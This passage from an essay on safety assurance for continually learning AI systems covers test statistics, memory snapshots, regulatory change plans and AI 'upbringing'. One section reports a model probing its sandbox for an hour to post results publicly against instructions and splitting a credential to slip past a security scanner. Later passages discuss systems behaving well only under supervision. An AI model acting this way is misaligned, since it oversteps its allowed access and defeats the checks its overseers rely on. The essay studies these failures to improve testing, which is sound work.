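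The errors may also differ in size. A language model learned in training how to interpret a note, and it may treat one remark as a permanent rule. NARS gives low confidence to a conclusion drawn from a single case, such as the rule that selling a car makes people rich. It can still overgeneralize if its description of a situation leaves out something important. Suppose ONA learns that deleting a file without confirmation satisfies a user who has asked for the deletion. If the files so far were all unimportant and the belief doesn't record this, ONA may later apply the belief to a valuable file.

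Conduct could also change suddenly in NARS, because one more success can raise an action's expectation above ONA's decision threshold. A small change in a belief then produces a large change in conduct, as a single refund seems to have done in the customer-service experiment.

The gradual decline during self-training has no direct counterpart in NARS, because learning never changes its inference rules. The experiments with memory snapshots are more relevant. An experimenter could repeat them with ONA, for example by saving the memories from Hammer's ten Pong runs, switching off learning and random trials, and presenting each copy with the same sequence of ball positions. Any differences in how the copies moved the bat would then come from their experience.

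## What tests before deployment can establish

Suppose an experimenter saves ten ONA memories in this way, tests them and finds no fault. A customer will use an eleventh copy with its own history. The ten results are some evidence about how that copy will behave, and we can calculate how strong the evidence is.

### Tests without a failure

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a system that fails in each trial with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a large p would make this chance very small, a clean series of tests is good evidence that the true p is lower. Setting the chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

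p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n for large n, so a thousand such trials give a bound of about 0.003. If the true failure rate were higher, the tester would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

The formula assumes that p is the same in every trial and that the trials resemble real use. It also requires the tester to count the trials correctly, which is easy to get wrong with a system that learns.

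### One history is one trial

If a tester puts a thousand questions to one trained copy of NARS, the bound of 0.003 applies only to that copy, in its present state, for questions of that kind. It doesn't apply to other copies, because all thousand answers come from one training history. To learn about the design, the tester has to train several copies on separate histories and count each history as one observation.

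| Copies with separate histories, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the share of histories that lead to failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

Suppose one history in ten produces a copy that closes the greenhouse vents in hot weather. A tester who examines one copy has a 90 per cent chance of picking a good one, and asking it more questions won't change that. With 20 copies, the chance of missing the problem falls to 12 per cent, and with 29 it falls below 5 per cent.

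Copies with different histories usually have some behaviour in common. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people in each household, whose opinions tend to be alike. They measure the likeness with a correlation ρ. If k copies each answer m questions, the answers are worth about as much as

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 50 questions to each of 20 copies produce 1,000 answers that are worth only 39. Asking each copy 1,000 questions raises this to 40. But 1,000 answers from 200 copies, at five questions each, are worth 333, so a tester with a limited budget should usually spend it on more histories.

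Testers can try every history only when the histories are very short. With ten possible inputs, there are 11,110 histories of one to four inputs. A tester can run them all from one saved memory, and if none leads to a failure, this proves that the system won't fail on those histories from that starting point, with the timing and random numbers fixed. But there are ten billion histories of ten inputs, and at one second each, one computer would need 317 years to run them. Even a fixed set of 20 lessons can come in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

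A random sample doesn't have to cover all these possibilities, just as a pollster doesn't have to interview the whole country. But the tester must draw histories in the proportions that will occur in use. If all the test greenhouses are in Norway, the bound doesn't apply to customers in Spain. Nobody knows the proportions that will occur in use for a system that has to accept tasks its designers didn't expect.

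For a narrow job, a tester might get reasonably close. Suppose ONA takes one reading a minute in a greenhouse, runs ten cycles of 10 milliseconds after each, and then waits. A simulation that skips the waiting can process a year's 525,600 readings in 14.6 hours, so a hundred computers can simulate 300 years in less than two days. The greenhouse itself, including gardeners who make realistic mistakes, is much harder to simulate.

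The resulting bound of 1 per cent might satisfy someone with one greenhouse, but a manufacturer with 10,000 customers would have to accept that about a hundred of them could end up with a harmful copy. Many copies might also fail at the same time, because their histories are no longer independent if a supplier sends all the customers the same wrongly labelled tank.

### Very rare failures

Some uses require far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. By the 3/n rule, establishing the limit with 95 per cent confidence takes three billion flights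 without a failure.

For a fixed program, 10,000 copies running for an hour provide as much evidence as one copy running for 10,000 hours. This is not true of NARS. The 10,000 copies show how it behaves in its first hour, while the single copy shows how it behaves after more than a year of one particular set of experiences. Failures that take longer than an hour to develop won't appear in the hour-long test, however many copies are run.

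Butler and Finelli note that if a program receives only one input a day and a tester can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same reliability falls to 1.32 years. They add that few real-time systems are like this, and that someone has to determine whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that combining testing with models of a program's structure and arguments from good engineering practice raises the reliability one can justify, but not to the levels that the most critical systems need. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the levels that scientific evidence can support "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international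 safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

These limits apply to ordinary software too. Testing is still useful for an adaptive reasoner, since a tester can establish that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, or perhaps 0.1 per cent. But a claim of one failure in a billion has to be supported by a proof or by some safeguard outside the learner.

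### Systems that have changed since the test

Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the failure rate changes over time, the tester has to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, starting the system in a random state that it could have reached by then. They consider this even harder than the problem they had already found intractable.

Testing NARS always involves this harder problem. The only realistic way to obtain a typical six-month-old memory is to give a copy six months of experience, real or simulated. The tester can save each copy's memory every month, test all the saved versions and count a history as a failure if any of them fails. If 300 year-long histories pass, at most about 1 per cent of such histories would fail any monthly test. The bound doesn't cover failures between tests or in the second year.

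Engineers have tried to predict the reliability of programs that change as people repair them. They repeatedly run a program until it fails and correct the fault, then extrapolate from the improvement so far. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

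This method assumes that the program keeps getting better. But a program that learns may get worse, because a new belief can introduce a fault. We therefore can't infer from a year of steady improvement in the greenhouse how NARS will behave after someone relabels a tank.

A more direct comparison is possible if the tester has saved the earlier memory. Let b be an upper limit on how often the old version fails, and d an upper limit on how often the new version acts differently from the old one in the same situations. Then

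failure rate of the new version ≤ b + d.

Whenever the new version fails, either the old version would have done the same thing and failed too, or the two versions act differently. So if b is 0.01 and the versions act differently in at most 5 per cent of situations, the new failure rate is at most 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06.

The tester can estimate d by checking whether the two versions act alike, without knowing which action is right, so large comparisons are easy to run. If the versions act alike in all of 300 randomly chosen situations, d is at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. But the limit gets weaker as the system learns useful things, because every improvement also counts as a difference. It also applies only to the two memories compared, and NARS will have changed again by the next cycle.

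### Capacity to learn

Some properties might change less than behaviour does. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's skill at time t, S(t), from the rate at which that skill changes, S′(t). An ordinary program's skill is constant, so its rate of change is zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off. In NARS, skill may keep changing, but Wang thinks the capacity to learn stays roughly constant, because experience doesn't alter the rules and control mechanism it depends on.

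He therefore recommends dynamic tests, which measure improvement during a period of training. Suppose one copy of NARS goes from 60 to 80 points in ten lessons and another goes from 85 to 86. The second copy would rank higher on a single test at the end, but the first would rank higher on a dynamic test because it improved more. The tester still has to allow for the second copy having less room to improve, since it started near the top of the scale.

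We can't take the constant rate literally, since a copy that gained two points per lesson would eventually pass the maximum of 100. Measured learning speed also depends on what a system already knows and how many other tasks compete for its time. Wang's claim is more plausible as a claim about the learning mechanism. It suggests an experiment in which we save a system's memory at several ages and teach each version the same unfamiliar task. If the older versions learn much more slowly, the learning capacity that matters to a user hasn't stayed constant.

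Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) propose more detailed measures in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. They criticize most existing intelligence tests for measuring performance at a single point in time, which misses the change that distinguishes adaptive systems. Their measures include how long a system takes to reach a given level of performance, how much earlier training helps, and how much of an old skill it loses while learning a new one.

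Suppose a fresh copy of NARS needs 40 lessons to reach a score of 0.9 at controlling the vents, while a copy that has had 30 lessons with the heater needs only 25. The heater lessons saved 15 vent lessons, but the second copy took 55 lessons in total, so the heater lessons weren't worthwhile if their only purpose was to prepare it for the vents. A tester should also retest the heater skill after the vent lessons, in case they displaced it.

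Measuring how quickly a copy learns does not show whether it will behave well, since a fast learner can also pick up a harmful habit quickly. For safety, the number of corrections a copy needs before it stops doing something is more informative. In NARS this number depends on how much evidence the copy already has, so the tester has to measure it again as the system ages.

Bieger and colleagues also want to test whether a system understands a situation by asking it to predict what will happen, achieve goals, explain the situation and recreate it. In the greenhouse, NARS might have to predict what will happen if the vents are closed in June, plan how to cool the plants, explain why they wilted and describe how to make the greenhouse overheat. A system that can do all four should cope better with unfamiliar weather than one that has only memorized a temperature.

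They also say that if a system understands our values, we can be relatively confident that it will take the right things into account in unforeseen situations. This is less convincing for NARS. A copy may correctly predict that closed vents will kill the plants and still close them, because it still has a goal it acquired in winter, even though the reason for that goal no longer applies. Testers therefore need to test separately what the system understands and what it does when its goals conflict.

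No single test battery could cover all this. Bieger and colleagues call the search for one futile and argue for a theory of tasks, from which a tester could construct tests for a particular system and purpose. Wang similarly treats each test as evidence that can't settle the matter permanently. In *The Evaluation of AGI Systems*, Wang (2010) argues for both comparing systems empirically with human intelligence and analysing the assumptions behind their designs theoretically. The same combination makes sense for safety. If a designer has proved that NARS can't execute an operation outside its table, the tester can skip that question and concentrate on how NARS uses the operations it has.

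### Testing a copy

Direct testing changes NARS, since every question adds to its memory and shifts its priorities. Testers can avoid this by working on a snapshot, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their office assistant. Saving the memory of one NARS and loading it into another is technically easy, according to *A General Theory of Intelligence*.

The tester saves a snapshot of the system's memory at a chosen moment, loads it into a second computer that has no access to the real equipment, and tests the copy. Afterwards the tester deletes the copy and reloads the snapshot for the next test. Each test therefore starts from the same state, and the system in the greenhouse continues undisturbed.

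For this to work, the snapshot has to include the beliefs, the priorities, the queue of waiting events, the clock and the state of the random-number generator. The tester also has to reproduce the environment and the timing of the inputs.

A tester can examine how sensitive a system is to a particular experience by starting two copies from the same snapshot, giving them the same inputs except for one episode, and comparing what they do afterwards. In the greenhouse, one copy might receive ten false reports from gardeners that tank 2 contains fertilizer, while the other receives ten harmless reports about something else. If only the first copy sprays the plants, and the result is the same when the experiment is repeated with different random numbers, the false reports are the cause.

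A tester can also search for the shortest history that leads to harm. If six inputs are enough to make a copy spray weedkiller, we know the system is easy to mislead. If a long search finds nothing shorter than 500 inputs, that is encouraging, but a shorter history may still exist. Because the search is selective, we can't use the share of harmful histories it finds to estimate how often they would occur in normal use.

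A single harmful test run disproves the claim that the system never does harm, provided the run fairly simulated something that could happen. If testing finds no harm, even over a thousand runs, that can only make the claim more probable.

Bieger and colleagues distinguish tests that look only at a system's behaviour from tests that also examine its internals. A tester who can read an ONA memory could list every link currently strong enough for ONA to execute a dangerous operation. This might reveal a danger that no test question triggered. It wouldn't reveal links that ONA could derive an hour later from beliefs it already has.

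### Keeping the tested version

An operator can keep a test result valid by preventing the system from changing afterwards. In many programs this means turning off the part that learns, but NARS has no separate part for learning. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that reasoning and learning are the same process in NARS, and that every step of reasoning changes the memory. If the memory couldn't change, NARS couldn't carry a conclusion from one cycle to the next.

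The operator can instead restore the tested snapshot after every task. NARS still reasons freely during a task, but it starts each one from the same memory. This makes it much more like an ordinary program, so a tester can sample tasks instead of whole histories. However, NARS can't use what it learned in one task in later ones. If a gardener tells it that a vent is broken, someone has to tell it again after every reset.

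Some jobs don't divide into separate tasks, but an operator could restore the snapshot every night, so that each day would be a separate short history with the same starting point. After 300 clean test days, the upper bound on the daily failure rate is 1 per cent. But at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 97 per cent. To get an upper bound of 1 per cent on the risk over the whole year, the tester needs about 109,000 clean days.

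This is almost exactly the number of days in 300 separate years, so the nightly reset doesn't reduce the total amount of testing. But the test days can all run at the same time, and days from real greenhouses also count as evidence, as long as the conditions stay the same. Evidence about a system that never resets gradually goes out of date, because it was collected when the system had less history.

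The operator can also let a second copy continue learning away from the equipment. Every month the operator tests this copy and, if it passes, uses its memory as the new snapshot. The greenhouse then benefits from experience after a delay of up to a month. A long series of updates needs an overall error limit, like the one Wu and colleagues set for self-modifying programs.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

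When a company wants to update an approved product, regulators could review every change, but this would be slow. If they instead gave a single permanent approval, it would soon refer to a version of the product that no longer exists. The United States and the European Union both let a company describe some changes before making them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices in advance through predetermined change control plans. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve such plans. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

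Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners and release a new version only if that version misses at most 5 per cent of strokes in a fresh set of scans. The plan might also forbid using the software to look for tumours. If the FDA approves the plan, it approves a range of possible versions and a test for each without having seen any of them.

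Testing before deployment is easiest when the software stays fixed between releases, because the manufacturer can test each version before a patient depends on it. The FDA's guidance also allows plans for automatic changes, including changes that differ from one hospital to another. These changes need more caution because copies of the software can diverge, and a test of one then no longer covers the others.

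Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar purpose. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for selecting job applicants, must show that their systems meet the Act's requirements, and must show this again after a "substantial modification". But if a system continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original technical documentation.

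The EU rule does not apply yet, because an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Companies therefore don't yet know from experience how precisely they will have to describe the future performance of a system that learns.

A provider of NARS couldn't list the beliefs the system will acquire, but could list what will stay the same, such as the operations and the decision threshold, and allow beliefs about the greenhouse to change. That would define a range of systems by their invariants. Article 43(4) also requires the provider to determine their performance in advance, which would be much harder because two copies within the range can perform very differently. Nightly resets and a test before each new snapshot would help, since the provider could then reject versions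 that perform badly. A NARS that learns continuously and accepts any task would fit poorly under either rule, since its provider can't say what it will be doing in a year.

### Failures that first appeared in use

Advance approval works for changes that someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures, missed by the company's pre-deployment tests, in a general-purpose model that can work on a problem for very long periods without supervision. OpenAI had given the model to a limited number of its own staff and was monitoring how they used it.

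In one case, the model was looking for a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the competition's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the outside world, found one, and posted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this step.

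In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. Because each action could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI now monitors the sequence of actions as well as each individual action.

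The first case shows why the length of a test matters. If a model needs an hour to find a way out, a 30-minute test will record no failure, however often the tester repeats it. We can't attribute the failures to accumulated experience alone, since the model was also more capable and more persistent than its predecessors. But OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. ONA can lose a warning in a somewhat similar way when its memory fills up, and a short test could miss that too.

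OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can stop a session and alert the user. It then recreated a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company warns that such replays don't always produce the same behaviour, because of randomness and because it can't reconstruct the original environment perfectly.

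One action in the low-severity group was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out before taking effect. A tester who grades failures only by their consequences may therefore underestimate a dangerous tendency.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks. It doesn't say how many sessions there were, so we can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound would be 1 per cent with 300 independent sessions and 0.1 per cent with 3,000, and it would apply only to sessions like those OpenAI's staff had run so far. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers also need monitoring and the ability to pause a system or return to an earlier version.

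## Whether controlled upbringing can supply the missing assurance

If no proof or test covers every experience a learning system may have, its keepers can try to control those experiences. In 2015, Bieger and colleagues argued that nobody can prove an AGI safe in advance and proposed educating it instead. They adopted Alan Turing's suggestion to build a machine like a child and then teach it, because writing out by hand everything even a child knows would be nearly impossible. Such a system would start with very little knowledge and only the equipment its keepers gave it.

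The keepers would choose what the system meets and teach it peaceful ways of achieving its goals, on the theory that it is unlikely to consider using skills it has never learned. They would also watch for danger signs, such as the system improving itself rapidly, acquiring more computers or learning about warfare. Bieger and colleagues give the example of learning to read and getting internet access. A system with both could take in a vast amount of knowledge, so cautious keepers would hold back at least one. They could also reset the system, and they should let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with. All this assumes that danger builds up gradually. Bieger and colleagues think it does, since even the most extreme forecasts don't predict that a system will go from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step.

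Wang called for an education theory for NARS in 2004. Because NARS keeps changing, he expects its tutors to influence it without fully controlling it, much as human teachers do with their students. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he adds that nobody could prove such a theory in advance. Researchers would learn most of it by raising early systems, as many parents learn by raising their children.

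### What the lessons settle

Let e be the lessons and x everything the system experiences afterwards. Its memory is then D(ex), where ex means e followed by x, and a guarantee takes the form

for every x in X, D(ex) has P.

The claim now has to hold only for histories that begin with e, but education doesn't reduce the number of input sequences that can follow. If ten inputs are possible at each step, fixing the first four excludes 9,999 out of every 10,000 histories, but the next six inputs can still come in a million combinations, exactly as many as the first six inputs of a system that had no lessons. Education does provide a known starting point, D(e), which the keepers can inspect and test before anyone else interacts with the system.

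How much this is worth depends on how easily later experience can undo the lessons. Suppose a teacher has a copy of NARS close the vents of a simulated greenhouse on 20 hot days, and the plants wilt every time. By ONA's formula, the link from closing the vents in hot weather to healthy plants has an expectation of 0.5/21, or about 0.02. After deployment, a user types in that closing the vents in hot weather keeps plants healthy. NARS counts a sentence without a truth-value as nine favourable observations, so after k such sentences the expectation is

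(9k + 0.5) / (9k + 21).

This value is 0.32 after one sentence, 0.47 after two and 0.57 after three, so a copy with 20 lessons crosses a decision threshold of 0.5 at the third sentence. An untaught copy would cross it after one sentence, and a copy with 100 lessons after twelve.

The teacher can therefore promise that this link won't lead a copy with 100 lessons to close the vents until the copy has received more than 100 units of opposing evidence. But the promise holds only while the copy retains its lessons, and ONA tends to discard links that record failures before others.

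An operator can keep X small by continuing the control after deployment, for example by accepting sentences only from the head gardener. This is feasible in a greenhouse, but a general assistant takes input from everyone who uses it, so each user is in effect another teacher. Other machines may teach it too. Wang expects that copies of NARS in a community could adopt goals from one another without knowing the reasons for them. He told Muehlhauser that controlling experience would probably be the main way to make AGI safe, but that even this couldn't guarantee safety.

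### A pupil that cares about the lessons

Education also depends on a learner that can respond to it. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, argues that training matters more than architecture for a sufficiently capable AI. In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies with an imaginary chess program that lives with a loving family. It wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. The family's kindness has no effect because nothing in the program responds to it. Children learn to get along with other children largely because they want to play, and Byrnes says this motivation comes from the child's brain. Viteri concedes that a programmer has to build something in, but thinks a little is enough.

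Byrnes's objection applies to NARS. Teaching NARS that closed vents kill plants gives it a belief, but NARS has no reason to act on that belief without a goal that involves the plants. The teacher has to enter that goal as well, and NARS may later forget it.

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) describes a class of systems, experience-based AI (EXPAI), that would build in more of what education needs. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an EXPAI system makes many tiny changes to itself without first proving that they will help, and keeps those that work.

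The system's knowledge consists of small units called granules, which it can use both to predict events and to work out how to achieve a goal. A new granule starts with very low confidence, so at first the system uses it only to make predictions. If these come true, the granule gradually begins to influence what the system does. Otherwise, the system eventually deletes it without ever having acted on it. In a greenhouse, the system would have to make correct predictions from the idea that closed vents keep plants healthy before acting on that idea. ONA, by contrast, has a threshold of 0.5 and may act after one success.

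People give an EXPAI system its requirements, which are goals to achieve and constraints that describe states to avoid. People can revise the requirements at any time, but the system can't delete them or alter the routine that derives subgoals. It must also have a permanent goal of keeping its knowledge of the world up to date, so that it can't avoid noticing a violation by not looking. Before it commits to a subgoal, it simulates the consequences and checks them against the requirements.

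This check is meant to prevent mistakes like the one NARS made when a goal it had acquired in winter led it to close the vents in June. An EXPAI system would first predict what closing them would do to the plants. But it would base that prediction on its granules, and if it had never experienced heat, it might predict no harm. The designer can guarantee that the check takes place, but its result still depends on the system's history, so the curriculum has to include hot days.

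In the talk *About Understanding and Values*, which presents ideas rather than results, Steunebrink adds an early "sensitivity period". A young system would readily accept constraints and become less open to new ones as it grew. Its knowledge about each constraint would become so entangled with its other knowledge that changing that knowledge would produce contradictions, and the constraint would become a stable value. The system should then resist even people who give it tasks that violate its values.

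NARS has no early period whose lessons resist later change, because revision gives the same result whichever evidence arrives first. If such a period could be built, it would stop a user from undoing 20 lessons with three sentences, but it would also preserve the teacher's mistakes. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* acknowledges that designers and teachers aren't wise enough to raise a flawless system, so people must be able to revise the requirements. A mature system would have to accept a correction from the right person and reject the same words from anyone else. Steunebrink suggests that the law should probably restrict who may teach "baby AGIs".

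### Examining the pupil

The teacher has to test whether the lessons worked. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, a test consists of a task, the system attempting it, some pressure, a person who judges the result, and consequences. After the test, that person may deploy the system, give it more lessons or scrap it, or may discover that the requirements were wrong.

The task should test understanding rather than recall of a memorized answer. If a system sees a picture of an upside-down table and has to say whether it is a table, a yes or no reveals very little. It shows more understanding if it replies that the object would serve as a table if turned over, and more still if it works out for itself that it can climb on a table to reach something high. In the greenhouse, a teacher could jam the vents on a hot day and see whether NARS lowers the blinds instead.

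The teacher applies pressure by making the task hard to complete without breaking a constraint. For example, the teacher might ask NARS to save energy on a night when letting the plants freeze would save the most. These trials should begin where failure would do little harm. The teacher can also add noise or reduce computing time to see whether performance declines gradually or collapses. A system that understands its situation should detect the interference and report that it is no longer confident, even if its performance has not yet dropped.

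Some evidence suggests that systems of this type can learn from people. *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) reports that AERA, a prototype, learned by observation to hold a spoken dialogue, including when to take turns and what a pointing finger refers to. Its 73 utterances contained four minor grammatical errors. That is impressive for a system that started with so little, but learning a skill does not show that the system would keep to a constraint under pressure.

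Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink (2017), in *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, note that a pupil with a bad result may lack the skill, have misunderstood the instructions or not care about doing well. They propose a framework for "artificial pedagogy" that relates learners, tasks, training, testing and teaching, but say that a full theory is far beyond the scope of their paper, so the education theory Wang had called for 13 years earlier was still missing. The teaching would also be slow. Davey (2016), in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, describes EXPAI as requiring extensive in-person work and making teachers more responsible than programmers for how a system turns out.

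### Failed upbringings

Human upbringing often fails, and readers of the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang argued about how much this matters. One pointed out that most children grow up to be average people, not tyrants. Another asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. A reader made a more useful point for software, noting that an AI's keepers can control its development more closely than any parent can control a child's. They can copy it, reset it and read its memory.

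Unlike a school, a developer can educate many copies of the same reasoner and discard those that turn out badly. Suppose one education in ten turns out badly, and a test catches 90 per cent of the bad results while passing all the good ones. Out of 1,000 educated copies, 900 good ones and 10 bad ones pass, so the chance that a copy is bad falls from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. But if the developer then duplicates one of the copies that passed and sells it to 10,000 customers, there is a 1.1 per cent chance that all of them get a bad one.

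The calculation also assumes that keepers can recognise bad copies. A capable system might behave well during its education because it knows that its keepers are watching. Bieger and colleagues reply that a baby-level system couldn't fool its keepers or hide its intelligence, and *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* likewise recommends regular tests before a system becomes capable of deception. This is reasonable for a very weak system, but it is less clear how the keepers would know when that stage had ended, since a system able to deceive them could also hide that ability.

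A system can also learn to behave differently under supervision without any concept of deception. Suppose NARS has the goal of keeping the vents closed, and a gardener reopens them whenever he is present. NARS fails in four attempts with the gardener present, then succeeds in four while he is away. Its expectation that closing the vents will work is now 0.1 when he is present and 0.9 when he is away, so it closes them only when he is away.

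The teacher can prevent it by watching through a camera and reopening the vents remotely, so that the gardener's presence makes no difference. Someone who reads the memory might also notice that a link about vents mentions the gardener.

### Pupils that have already read the library

Most AI agents in 2026 run on language models, which developers first train to predict vast amounts of text and only afterwards teach how to behave. By the time that teaching starts, the model can already write programs and describe how people deceive each other. Developers can test it before letting it act, because it has no tools during the first stage, but the model they test is already capable. The reply that a baby can't deceive its keepers therefore doesn't apply to these models. It does apply to a NARS that starts with an empty memory, but not to one whose developer has loaded a large snapshot of knowledge.

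*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice of adding values after skills to the limits of early models. Researchers concentrated on making those models more capable, and added values once models had become powerful. The paper proposes teaching values from the first piece of training text. Developers would rewrite the text from a lasting first-person point of view, include social experience and arrange it in a sensible learning order. Aydin and colleagues hope this would make values much harder to separate from skills.

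Some experimental evidence suggests that early training data affects a model's later behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI systems in the initial training data made models behave worse when they were told that they were AI assistants. Adding text about well-behaved AI improved their behaviour, and the effect persisted through later training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that values taught only at the end of training are shallow, and that further training on as few as ten hostile examples can undo them. A fair test of early teaching would be to train a model that had learned its values from the start on the same ten examples.

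The order of examples late in training can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents safety examples in stages, from easy to hard. In three model families, this made safe behaviour hold up much better against unfamiliar requests and attempts to trick the model, without reducing general abilities. The models had already been pretrained, so this is closer to retraining an existing model than to controlling its upbringing from the start.

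*Formal Raising* (2026) objects that raising a model on carefully chosen text does not settle how to check the values it has absorbed. It proposes combining the upbringing with explicit formal properties that influence both the model's development and its choice of actions. For the greenhouse, a similar combination would mean teaching NARS when to open the vents while keeping the small fixed program that opens them at 34°C whatever NARS has learned.
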